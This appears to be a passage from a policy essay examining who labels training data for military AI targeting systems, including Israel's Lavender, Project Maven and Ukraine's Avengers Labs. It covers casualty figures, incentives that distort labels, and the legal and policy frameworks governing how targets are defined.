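The lecture is harder to reconcile with the denial. In footage Abraham obtained, the Unit 8200 officer described a system that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that the system had helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also insisted that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the army's statement.

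Even by the army's own account, its analysts supply the categories, because its tools draw on intelligence that analysts had previously "gathered, assessed, and categorized". A mistaken entry could mislead both a person who searches the database and a program that learns from it. The army's rules define human targets as members of an armed group, such as "Hamas's military wing", or people who participate directly in hostilities. This standard is narrower than the one the source close to the training team described.

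The best defence of such a system is that the alternative may be worse. The army says that it faces tens of thousands of militants who hide among civilians, and that cross-referencing makes analysts less prone to error. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate. One of Abraham's sources said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so you accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that come with it. This reasoning gives little weight to false positives. Neustein's *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) defends Lavender as inevitable. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concerns an analysis that found Lavender unlawful.

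To test the comparative defence, the army would have to let analysts judge a random sample of people without Lavender and measure their errors against the same standard. It has published no such comparison.

### Who the dead were

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a classified database that the magazine had investigated with Local Call and the Guardian. The database listed 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it recorded 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 dead by then, so fighters named in the database made up 17% of the total.

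The headline figure of 83% counts as civilians all the dead whom the database doesn't list as fighters. The magazine's sources said the real number of dead fighters was probably higher, because the database leaves out those the army couldn't identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The Health Ministry's total is probably too low as well, which would push the civilian share back up. The army didn't dispute the findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect, without further explanation.

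The 83% figure doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy. If every strike had killed one correctly identified fighter and five bystanders, 83% of the dead would have been civilians. According to Abraham's sources, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter during some of the first weeks, so bystanders could account for the whole figure.

The size of the database is mildly reassuring about Lavender. The army later listed 47,653 members of the groups, so it had not obviously exaggerated their number when it marked 37,000 people. But two lists of similar length can contain different names. The army could match the names to see how far the lists agree, and this would be a fairly independent check if the later list came from the groups' own documents, as the magazine's sources said. Journalists obtained only the totals, so they could not make the comparison.

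The investigation reveals more about labels from the field. In late 2024, the army's Southern Command estimated that its forces had killed about 17,000 militants. It had no list of names, and its estimate was nearly twice the number that military intelligence could name several months later. A security source confirmed that the early counts relied on commanders' statements, such as "I killed five terrorists". In Rafah, a battalion recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Haaretz found that only 10 of 200 reported "terrorists" in another area could be verified as Hamas operatives. These cases may be unusually bad, since journalists look for bad ones.

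The incentives resemble those in Colombia. Sariel sent subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, which they called the "war dashboard". Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, said that commanders lied about the numbers because the army measured success by killings. A program trained on the army's field reports would apply a different definition of a militant from one trained on the same army's named database.

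The ages and sexes of the dead are another clue. Tech for Palestine's *Killed in Gaza*, which reproduces a list from Gaza's health officials, had 72,835 names by May 2026, including 36,067 men and 11,733 women, not counting children and the elderly. If as many civilian men as women had died, about 24,000 men would remain, a third of everyone on the list. Many of them were presumably fighters. But civilian men may also have run greater risks than women, for example in rescue work, and an army that mistook civilian men for fighters would add to the surplus, particularly if it checked only that they were male.

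An Israeli source, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October*, reports that at least half of the Gazans killed in the nine months after the October 2025 ceasefire were likely combatants. This differs from the earlier estimate but doesn't contradict it, since this phase of the conflict was much less intense.

In October 2026, the Israeli army published names, roles and evidence for 170 dead journalists who it said had belonged to armed groups. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *IDF names 170 slain Gaza 'journalists' it says served in Hamas* that the army assigned 118 of them to Hamas and 49 to Islamic Jihad. The database gives outsiders a rare chance to examine individual labels and the reasons for them. Even those who were members may not have been lawful targets, since the ICRC's guidance counts propagandists as civilians unless they also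 take a direct part in the fighting. Because the army chose whom to include, readers can't tell from the database how many other journalists the army labelled wrongly.

Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), published on an activist website, reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel describe automated targeting in a documentary called *NAZA*. It also reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Twenty-four witnesses are harder to dismiss than the earlier six, though some may be the same people. Few of them are likely to have seen the training data, and prosecutions would discourage those who did from describing it.

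## Public statements about who labels drone footage

Governments are more open about programs that recognise objects in video than about programs that rate people, as Lavender reportedly did. They announce contracts, name suppliers and advertise the size of their datasets. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these statements about who labels footage for the US military, and less about who does it for Ukraine. But the announcements don't include the labelling instructions, which would show what annotators have to see before they mark a person as a soldier.

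### From an anonymous crowd to citizens with clearances

Some of the first annotators for the US military's Project Maven didn't know they were working for it. The Intercept (2019) reported, based on emails and interviews, that Google, then a contractor on Maven, sent raw overhead images to CrowdFlower in October 2017. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, splits work into tiny tasks and offers them to people online. Sites of this kind pay as little as a dollar an hour. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects to teach Google's program to tell them apart. An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed that they didn't know that the customer was Google or that the work was military.

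Workers who don't know a picture has a military use have no reason to favour one side when they label it. Figure Eight had many users in Russia, Venezuela and Indonesia, and some might have refused the work or done it differently if they had known who wanted it. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know.

Because of the secrecy, workers also could not judge the consequences of a mistake. Figure Eight did similar labelling for driverless cars, and a worker who assumed the pictures were for a car might sensibly mark every doubtful shape as a person, because hitting a pedestrian is worse than braking for a post. In a program that helps choose targets, labelling this way could add false positives. This probably made little difference to labels for buildings and trees. Engineers also improved the workers' guidelines over the first month, so the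 project controlled the categories even though outside workers drew the boxes.

Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing to the project, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which didn't answer.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images from satellites and aircraft, took over Maven in 2022. NGA (2024) then invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract so far, to supply labels for Maven and other programs that detect, track and classify objects. It posted the full request on a classified website, so outsiders can't see which categories it asked for. According to NGA's *Contract Announcements*, it awarded Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup, on 25 September 2025, and may spend up to $708.3 million on the contract over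 seven years. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reports that the startup beat the much larger Scale AI. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among the startup's partners, but doesn't describe how they will divide the labelling.

Enabled Intelligence's annotators differ greatly from the anonymous crowd. The company's job advertisement, *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, offers $20 to $24, presumably an hour, and requires US citizenship and eligibility for a top-secret clearance. More than half of the staff have disabilities, and many are neurodivergent. Melwood (2025), a disability organisation that helps recruit and train them, expects Sequoia to create up to 100 more jobs. At Melwood's training camps, people practise marking train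 tracks, vehicles and aircraft in satellite images. According to an older Technical.ly profile, the company also employs many military veterans.

These annotators are mostly civilians in an office in Virginia, but they all belong to one country and know that its military and intelligence services are the customer. The veterans may recognise a rocket launcher that a crowd worker would call a truck, but they may also bring a soldier's idea of who looks threatening. The company could test for both effects by giving veterans and their colleagues the same frames and comparing the answers.

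Melwood credits the teams with accuracy above 95% and with reducing bias in AI models. It doesn't explain what it compared the labels with or how it measured bias. An accuracy of 95% is plausible and useful for train tracks and aircraft, but it would mean much less for people. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 people were fighters, an annotator who marked nobody as a fighter would also be 95% accurate.

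### Half a million hours of somebody's footage

In 2026 Enabled Intelligence added more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine to a library it offers to government and commercial customers. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* reports that the labels cover objects in the air, types of vehicle and "ground activity". Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train programs on the footage. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, didn't reveal where the footage came from or name the company's defence customers.

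A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so 250 people would need a year to watch half a million hours of footage once. The company had 25 employees when Technical.ly profiled it, and although it has grown since, people probably didn't examine every minute. The company may have labelled a sample of frames, had people confirm labels suggested by a program, or bought footage that somebody else had already labelled. Each method would lead to different errors. Annotators who only confirmed suggestions might have missed the program's mistakes, for example, while bought labels could have come from Ukrainian soldiers.

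"Ground activity" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a truck is moving, which anyone can see, or that men are preparing an attack, which requires a judgment about their intentions. Kant expects the library to appeal to customers who want to do less labelling and validation themselves. Those customers would be adopting somebody else's definition of an activity, and they won't know that definition unless the company gives them its labelling instructions.

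### Volunteers, companies and perhaps soldiers

The best public account of who labels Ukraine's footage is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022 a group of volunteers began to collect and label footage from fixed cameras along main roads so that a program could track Russian vehicles. Those cameras became less useful after Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, and the group turned to drone video. The group later became the Avengers team inside the defence ministry's project for Delta, a system that puts reports and video from the front on a shared digital map.

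The ministry didn't have enough people to label everything, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep the labels consistent, the Avengers team wrote standards for things like image resolution, season and metadata (such as the time and place of a recording). CSIS doesn't name the companies or estimate how much each group labelled. It also doesn't describe how annotators were supposed to classify people in the images.

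Label Your Data, a Ukrainian company, says on its website that in 2022 and 2023 its annotators marked target locations in drone video to train a program that corrects artillery fire. It says they stayed in close contact with military staff in eastern Ukraine. The company doesn't connect this project with Avengers. It reports that the program reduced collateral damage but gives no figures. The annotators were presumably civilians, but they had strong reasons to treat a missed target as worse than a false detection, because their country was under attack and the soldiers advising them depended on the artillery.

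Soldiers classify drone footage for immediate use. Delta includes a video service called Vezha, in which several operators can watch the same drone feed and log tank positions, destroyed vehicles and artillery strikes. In the Ukrainian Ground Forces' job listing *UAV Intelligence Materials Decoder*, an assault battalion advertises for a specialist to interpret drone intelligence. Each log entry could serve as a label if somebody paired it with the video, but none of these sources reports that anyone does so. A developer could instead take only the raw video from Delta and have other people label it.

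Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has released more information over time. In December 2024 it declined to discuss Avengers, according to The Star's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024). In March 2026, Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that Ukraine was opening its data to allies who wanted to train drone software. In August the ministry described the training platform, Avengers Labs, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, and the ministry keeps adding more. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones. In the announcement, the ministry states who may use the data, but not who labelled it or checked the labels.

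### Checks on the labels and on the programs

CSIS describes one quality check, in which the Avengers team tests programs on a separate set of images that don't appear in the training data. For a program that recognises a particular Russian tank, for example, the set includes images of the tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. CSIS says this lets the team assess false positives accurately.

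The examples fit the opposite purpose, since a picture of a hidden tank tests whether the program misses tanks. To measure how often it mistakes something else for a tank, the team would need pictures of tractors, excavators and burnt-out wrecks. The test set may well contain some, but CSIS doesn't mention any. And if the same people labelled the training and test sets under the same instructions, a program could copy their mistakes about people and still pass.

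The ministry has also announced an independent review. Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment* reports that experts checked Delta, Vezha and Avengers against more than 160 information security requirements and found no deviations. Good security could stop an enemy from tampering with labels, but it would not prevent an honest annotator's mistakes, such as labelling a shovel as a rifle.

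According to the ministry, a program trained on the data now processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time". Taken literally, this is the share of real targets that the program finds:

targets found / (targets found + targets missed)

An outsider who wanted to know how many of the program's alerts are wrong would need a different ratio:

targets found / (targets found + false positives)

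The second figure can't be calculated from the first. In the theoretical example, the strict annotator also found about 70% of the fighters, yet 63 of the 98 people they marked were civilians. Ukraine's program could do much better than that, especially over trenches that nearly all civilians have fled. It could also do worse over an inhabited village, even if the 70% stayed the same.

The average may also hide large differences between classes. Suppose a month's video contains 400 vehicles and 600 soldiers. A program that found 380 of the vehicles and 320 of the soldiers would reach 70% overall while missing nearly half of the soldiers. Counting missed targets also requires knowing that they were there. If the ministry counted only targets its own operators had spotted, a camouflaged gun that both the operators and the program overlooked would not lower the score. For these reasons, the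 figure can't be compared with the roughly 60% reported for Maven, which measured correct identifications.

### Who counts as infantry

The ministry's list contains no class for civilians, medics, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ministry presents the list as a range of targets, so the dataset may still include such classes. CSIS doesn't mention any either, so whether they exist is unknown.

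Who labels the footage would affect what the program learns. To train an object detector, annotators usually draw a box around each object that belongs to a class, and the detector learns to ignore everything outside the boxes. A team that labels people could follow any of three conventions.

| Person in the frame | Box every person as "infantry" | Box only soldiers | Use separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
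| Soldier advancing | Infantry | Infantry | Soldier |
| Soldier with hands raised | Infantry | Infantry | Surrendering |
| Farmer crossing a field | Infantry | No box | Civilian |

The first convention would be tolerable for footage of trenches, where almost everyone is a soldier, but it would teach the program to label any person as "infantry". Under the second, the program can learn to ignore farmers if enough of them appear in the footage and annotators recognise them. But if an annotator overlooks a soldier, training treats that soldier as background too, and a developer can't tell from the file whether a person without a box was a civilian or a soldier the annotator missed.

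Only the third convention would teach the program to recognise surrender. A soldier who is clearly surrendering is still enemy infantry, so the descriptive label is correct, but nobody may attack him. Such cases aren't rare in a war full of drones. CSIS opens its study by quoting a Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow, told reporters in 2024 that AI models learn to recognise targets by shape and colour. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands is still wearing the same uniform.

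Even with a separate class, annotators would need more than one frame. A man may raise his arms to surrender, to keep his balance or to throw something at the drone, and the difference may only become clear a second later. The ministry counts its dataset in frames and doesn't say whether annotators see the video before and after each one.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, describes footage of attacks on soldiers, and of a soldier jumping or a driver swerving to avoid a drone. In video from combat flights, nearly everyone who runs from a drone is probably a soldier. A program that learned to associate running with soldiers would do well on similar video, but it could mistake civilians for soldiers, because civilians near the front also run from drones.

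The consequences depend on what happens after the program finds someone. In one use the ministry describes, an operator chooses the target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In another, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry's announcement doesn't make clear whether a person must approve this second kind of attack. CSIS had found earlier that people still made the decisions to attack. Another UNITED24 Media report lists controlling autonomous firing systems and detecting camouflaged personnel among the uses of AI at the front. If nobody looks at the picture before the drone strikes, the annotators' idea of infantry is the last human judgment about who that person is, though a commander will have judged who was likely to be in the area.

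### British companies and Ukrainian labels

On 24 August 2026 Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement that gives British developers access to Avengers Labs. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Germany had made a similar deal in April for data from Delta and other systems. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data, delays its release to protect troops, and doesn't let the companies download it.

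These precautions make sense during a war, but they could make the labels harder to check. A British company that wanted to know whether "infantry" includes wounded men would have to look at many frames, find out who labelled them and perhaps have someone else relabel them. The published terms don't specify whether companies may do any of this inside the secure platform. Anonymised data might still include a code for each annotator, which would be enough to pick out people who label unusually, or it might include no such code.

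Britain may use the data for more than steering drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain was considering "decision support and target identification functions". British forces could then apply definitions written for Ukraine's front line to a war with different uniforms, a different enemy and many more civilians.

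The first pilot project is even further from the battlefield. It uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to guard a British base against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The release mentions airports, prisons and railways as later possibilities. It doesn't specify which Ukrainian data the system uses, and a program that recognises vibrations may not use images of infantry at all. But protesters outside a base are civilians, so if any of the training examples came from a front line where almost everyone who approached was an enemy, the developers would need many new examples of people who weren't enemies.

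### Points for strikes

Ukraine gives its drone units points for successful strikes, and they can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The BBC reported in July 2025 that units upload video of their strikes and that staff in Kyiv analyse it before awarding points. Destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Capturing a soldier earned more points than killing one.

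Such rewards could influence which footage exists. A crew has good reason to film a strike on a tank clearly and keep the recording, but gains nothing from keeping an hour of footage of a village where nobody turned out to be a fighter. Strike videos will therefore show far more soldiers, relative to civilians, than most inhabited places have. Like drills full of armed figures, these videos could lead annotators to expect too many fighters. A program trained mainly on them could also label too many people as fighters, even if every label in its training data were correct.

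The rewards could also affect how crews describe what they filmed. When a destroyed tank is worth twice as much as a damaged one, a crew will be tempted to call a smoking tank destroyed. One drone pilot complained to the BBC that some units deliberately hit vehicles that were already out of action to earn points. If a developer trained a program on such videos without checking them, the program might classify wrecks as working tanks, and another crew might waste a drone on a wreck.

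Staff away from the front check the video, so the scheme is much harder to cheat than Colombia's rewards, under which soldiers could supply their own account of a killing. A reviewer in Kyiv can see whether the drone hit a tank and whether two units have claimed the same one. But the reviewer belongs to the same side as the crew and usually sees what the crew chose to upload. If the clip begins two seconds before the explosion, it won't show whether the man in it had been trying to surrender.

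The extra points for prisoners, by contrast, give crews a reason to notice, accept and record surrenders, so the archive may contain many of the examples that a "surrendering" class would need. Someone would still have to label them as surrenders rather than as infantry.

Neither the ministry nor CSIS states that decisions about points become training labels, though the two systems may be closely related. According to a headline on the ministry's website, Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets as hit each day, or about 2.4 million a year. Most of the frames in Avengers Labs also come from Delta, so a developer short of labels would be tempted to use these records. The ministry could settle the matter by publishing whether a frame's label can come from a strike report.

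### Russia's platform

Russia says it has built something similar. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a 12 October report by the state outlet Sputnik, quotes the defence ministry announcing a service that gives developers video of drones in combat. The ministry says more than 40 organisations have joined, but the report cites no other source for this. The ministry calls the footage "processed", which could mean that people have labelled it or only that they have cut it and removed locations. The report contains nothing about annotators, classes or checks.

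If the claim is true, two armies are now training software on video of the same front, and some of that video probably shows the same villages in the same weeks. Researchers have not been able to compare labels from two warring sides. This footage would let them do so, for example by asking Ukrainian and Russian annotators which people in a hundred neutral frames are soldiers. Neither army has any obvious reason to allow such a comparison while the war continues.

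### An old record of a school

Even a careful annotator's label can later become wrong. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Maven, whose software Palantir supplies, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not published its findings on the school strike by 26 November. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

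The reported error is in a record of a site, which people or software look up when they plan a strike, not in a training label. The reports don't suggest that a classifier mistook children for soldiers. But if a developer used a list of known military sites to label satellite images automatically, an outdated record could produce a wrong label.

Suppose an analyst correctly labels a building as a barracks in a 2016 photograph, and a school later moves in. The label is still correct for the 2016 photograph, so a program can safely train on the two together. But if a developer attaches the same label to a 2026 photograph of the same coordinates, the program learns to identify a school as a barracks. Asking five more analysts to check the old photograph wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all correctly say "barracks". The developer would need to know the date of each photograph and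 when someone last confirmed the building's use.

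## Who is entitled to define a target under law and military policy

Everyone agrees on what a barracks is, so a label for one is wrong only when somebody has the facts wrong. Armies disagree, however, about who counts as a human target. The laws of war regulate attacks and don't specify who should write the definition that a program learns. Lawyers therefore have to work out from rules about attacks how the law applies to the people who prepared the training data, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

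### What the laws of war imply for labels

Under the principle of distinction, a party to a war may direct attacks only at enemy fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines which traits a program may use to recognise people who may be attacked. It draws on a workshop with 15 experts. Some lawyers think a very general profile is hard to reconcile with the principle, because the law calls for individual judgments that take account of the circumstances. Others think armies have broad discretion in choosing profiles. SIPRI considers criteria unacceptable when they are unreasonable and produce foreseeable, systematic errors.

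A profile such as "young men who move in groups and carry weapons" would probably cross that line in a district where people hunt together or fire guns at celebrations. A profile based on prepaid phone use might also cross it, because civilians in some communities ordinarily use these phones. If an annotator applied either definition correctly, whoever wrote the definition would be at fault.

The rules on precautions may matter even more for labels. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, say bias is especially likely to affect this part of the law. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and armies must take constant care to spare civilians. According to SIPRI, these duties begin well before the attack and arguably cover the design of the program, including the choice of training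 data. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may violate these duties, even if nobody intended harm. An army that turned "enemy fighter killed" reports into labels, knowing that nobody had identified the dead, would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

"Arguably" is an important qualification because an annotator in Virginia who labels a frame in 2026 neither plans nor decides on a strike that an officer orders in 2030, and states disagree about what due diligence requires of them. The duty falls most clearly on the officer who relies on the program. That officer can hardly fulfil it without knowing what the labels mean, and the experts SIPRI consulted want armies to tell operators how people labelled the data.

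A separate rule forbids "adverse distinction", which is discrimination by race, religion, sex or similar traits. It protects prisoners, but lawyers haven't settled whether it applies to the choice of targets. If it does, an army might break the law by using a program that requires less evidence to target members of one ethnic group, as players of the shooter game did with Black men, even if the program makes fewer errors overall than the people it replaced.

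### Whether a weapons review would notice a wrong definition

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system, and that the definitions in regulations need to be updated to reflect this. Until then, an army that classifies such a program as a database, as Israel's does with Lavender, may see no need to review it as a weapon.

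Suppose the program does get a review. Of 1,000 people in the test footage, 50 are fighters and 20 are men who only raise money for the armed group, and the labelling guide counts both as members. A program that reproduces the labels perfectly flags 70 people and scores 100%. If the reviewers distrust the labels and get new ones under the ICRC's narrower definition, which treats the fundraisers as civilians, the program still scores 98%, even though 20 of the 70 people it flags, or 29%, are civilians. To notice this, the reviewers would have to look separately at the people flagged or read the labelling guide.

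Reading the guide reveals only the mistakes written in it. The platoon that treated every motorcyclist as hostile could have been working from a guide with no mistakes.

SIPRI regards weapons reviews as a good opportunity to check datasets, and suggests testing whether a program treats demographic groups differently. That test could show that the program flags too many men from one ethnic group, but it would miss a problem with fundraisers, who aren't a demographic group. SIPRI also reports a more basic doubt, that machine-learning systems are too opaque for anyone to audit sufficiently. This seems less serious for labels than for the rest of the program, because a lawyer can read a definition and look at a hundred labelled frames without understanding the network trained on them.

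Article 36 doesn't mention retraining, but many hold that a state should review a weapon again after modifying it, and the Red Cross adopted this view in a 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews. Redefining "operative" to include police officers calls for a new legal review even though the code and the drone stay the same, while adding more frames of the same kinds of tank to the training data probably doesn't.

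Lowering the cut-off can matter as much as retraining. In the earlier theoretical example, moving it from 1.5 to 0.5 raised the number of civilians marked from 63 to 293. It would therefore be sensible to start a new review whenever there is a substantial change in whom the program flags, whatever the cause. Lawyers can't spend months reviewing a program that changes every week, but they could approve a definition and a limit on false positives, and have engineers rerun a fixed set of cases after each update. If the results changed, the lawyers would review the program again. This check would detect drift from the approved version, but not mistakes in the fixed cases' labels.

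### What military policies say about labels

The most detailed of these policies is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do. Training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and accuracy includes how well people have drawn and labelled the boxes around objects. Staff must record where all data came from, including data from suppliers, and keep training data separate from test data. Those in charge must name people responsible for matters such as the correctness of the data. After retraining, staff must test both old and new behaviour. But the directive doesn't specify who may label data, whose definition labellers should use or how they should settle disagreements.

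Before British forces use foreign AI or data, including Ukrainian frames, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. For a frame labelled "infantry", that officer would presumably want to know who labelled it and what the word covers.

The directive suggests that developers may need to over-represent rare classes so that a program learns to recognise them, but this could accidentally shift the program's criterion. Suppose a developer fills half the training set with fighters, who make up 5% of the 1,000 people in the earlier example. If the labels are right and the program has the annotators' evidence, a score of 0.5 then corresponds to evidence of 1 instead of 2.47.

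| Fighters in the training data | Fighters flagged (of 50) | Civilians flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the population | 16 | 6 |
| 50%, after balancing | 42 | 151 |

A developer can correct the scores afterwards, but needs to know the real proportion of fighters to do so. In a war, estimates of that proportion usually come from one side's intelligence service.

Another provision lets staff argue that an AI system is acceptable if it is no riskier than the human decisions it replaces. This is reasonable for the ministry's own example, planning a lorry's route. In targeting, it would let a program inherit the platoon's false-positive rate if the platoon were the benchmark.

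The ministry's cover note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Projects that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they manage the added risk. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

American policy is less specific about labels. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. One principle calls for auditable data sources, which officials could interpret to include labels.

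In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, recommends tightening the existing definitions. Like the CSIS paper, it starts from the definition of an autonomous weapon, but a department could perfect that definition and still leave its annotators to decide who is a fighter.

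NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for steps to minimise unintended bias in datasets. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard. Such a standard would help allies who share data, but it wouldn't give them a common definition of a target. Britain and Norway, for example, are both NATO members but give their forces different instructions about people whose status is in doubt.

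### Civilian rules and a stalled treaty

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for data labelling that military policies lack. Providers of high-risk civilian systems must manage how they annotate and label data, state their assumptions about what the data measures, and look for biases likely to harm people. Their technical documentation must describe the labelling procedures where relevant. A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

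These rules would apply to a program that detects people in drone video if a company sold it to border guards, but not if the company sold it only to an army, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the rules did apply to an army, it would have to record what its annotators did, but the rules wouldn't specify whom to choose as annotators.

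The Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. States have made little progress in developing that law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons such as blinding lasers, held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Because the conference works by consensus, supporters kept weakening the text, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

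At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia objected to both. By half past three, the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Four days after that statement, its president told the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, as the speech's title puts it (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

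Even a successful conference might not have done much about how training data is labeled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons could leave out systems like Lavender, whose recommendations a person approves. SIPRI found that states increasingly raise bias in these talks but haven't discussed it in depth or included it in agreed documents. Ireland has proposed that future rules include positive obligations concerning bias, which could eventually cover the preparation of training data.

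### Who should set the criterion

When no rule sets how much evidence makes someone a target, whoever runs the labelling project usually decides. That choice greatly affects who is marked. Suppose soldiers consider missing a fighter ten times worse than marking a civilian, and villagers believe the reverse. In the crowd of 1,000 people, the soldiers' best criterion is 1.32, which marks 38 fighters and 89 civilians. The villagers' best criterion is 3.62, which marks about three fighters and almost certainly no civilians.

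Combatants have a strong claim to define the target because they know the battlefield, and their knowledge of weapons is current in a war whose tactics change by the month. A criterion that is too strict also endangers them, since a fighter the program misses may kill them. Their knowledge of weapons improves sensitivity, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to avoid missing a fighter. Combatants are also not neutral on that question, because a missed fighter endangers them and a wrongly flagged civilian does not. An army can use their judgment of what a man is holding without letting them decide how sure the program must be before it flags him.

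The law already gives commanders, advised by military lawyers, the decision to attack. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), American commanders and operators must use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. If a named general sets the criterion, a court or parliament knows whom to question, which is a considerable advantage over using a figure that nobody consciously chose.

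Responsibility doesn't protect commanders from the pressures on their subordinates, however. In Colombia, commanders created many of those pressures, and Lavender's operators described superiors shouting for more targets. The army's own lawyers may be more detached, but they can only judge the definition they are shown. A commander who receives a program whose threshold is already set may also be legally responsible for a choice that an engineer made. Commanders should therefore have to choose the criterion openly and in writing, and their responsibility for that choice should not exempt it from outside scrutiny.

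Independent experts could provide that scrutiny. Their promotion doesn't depend on how many people are killed, and a panel of lawyers, statisticians and regional specialists could notice problems that one profession would miss. Britain's directive JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects, and the defence ministry has an outside ethics panel. But when the panel discussed the directive in May 2024, officials asked for advice on putting it into practice "rather than taking feedback on the text", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

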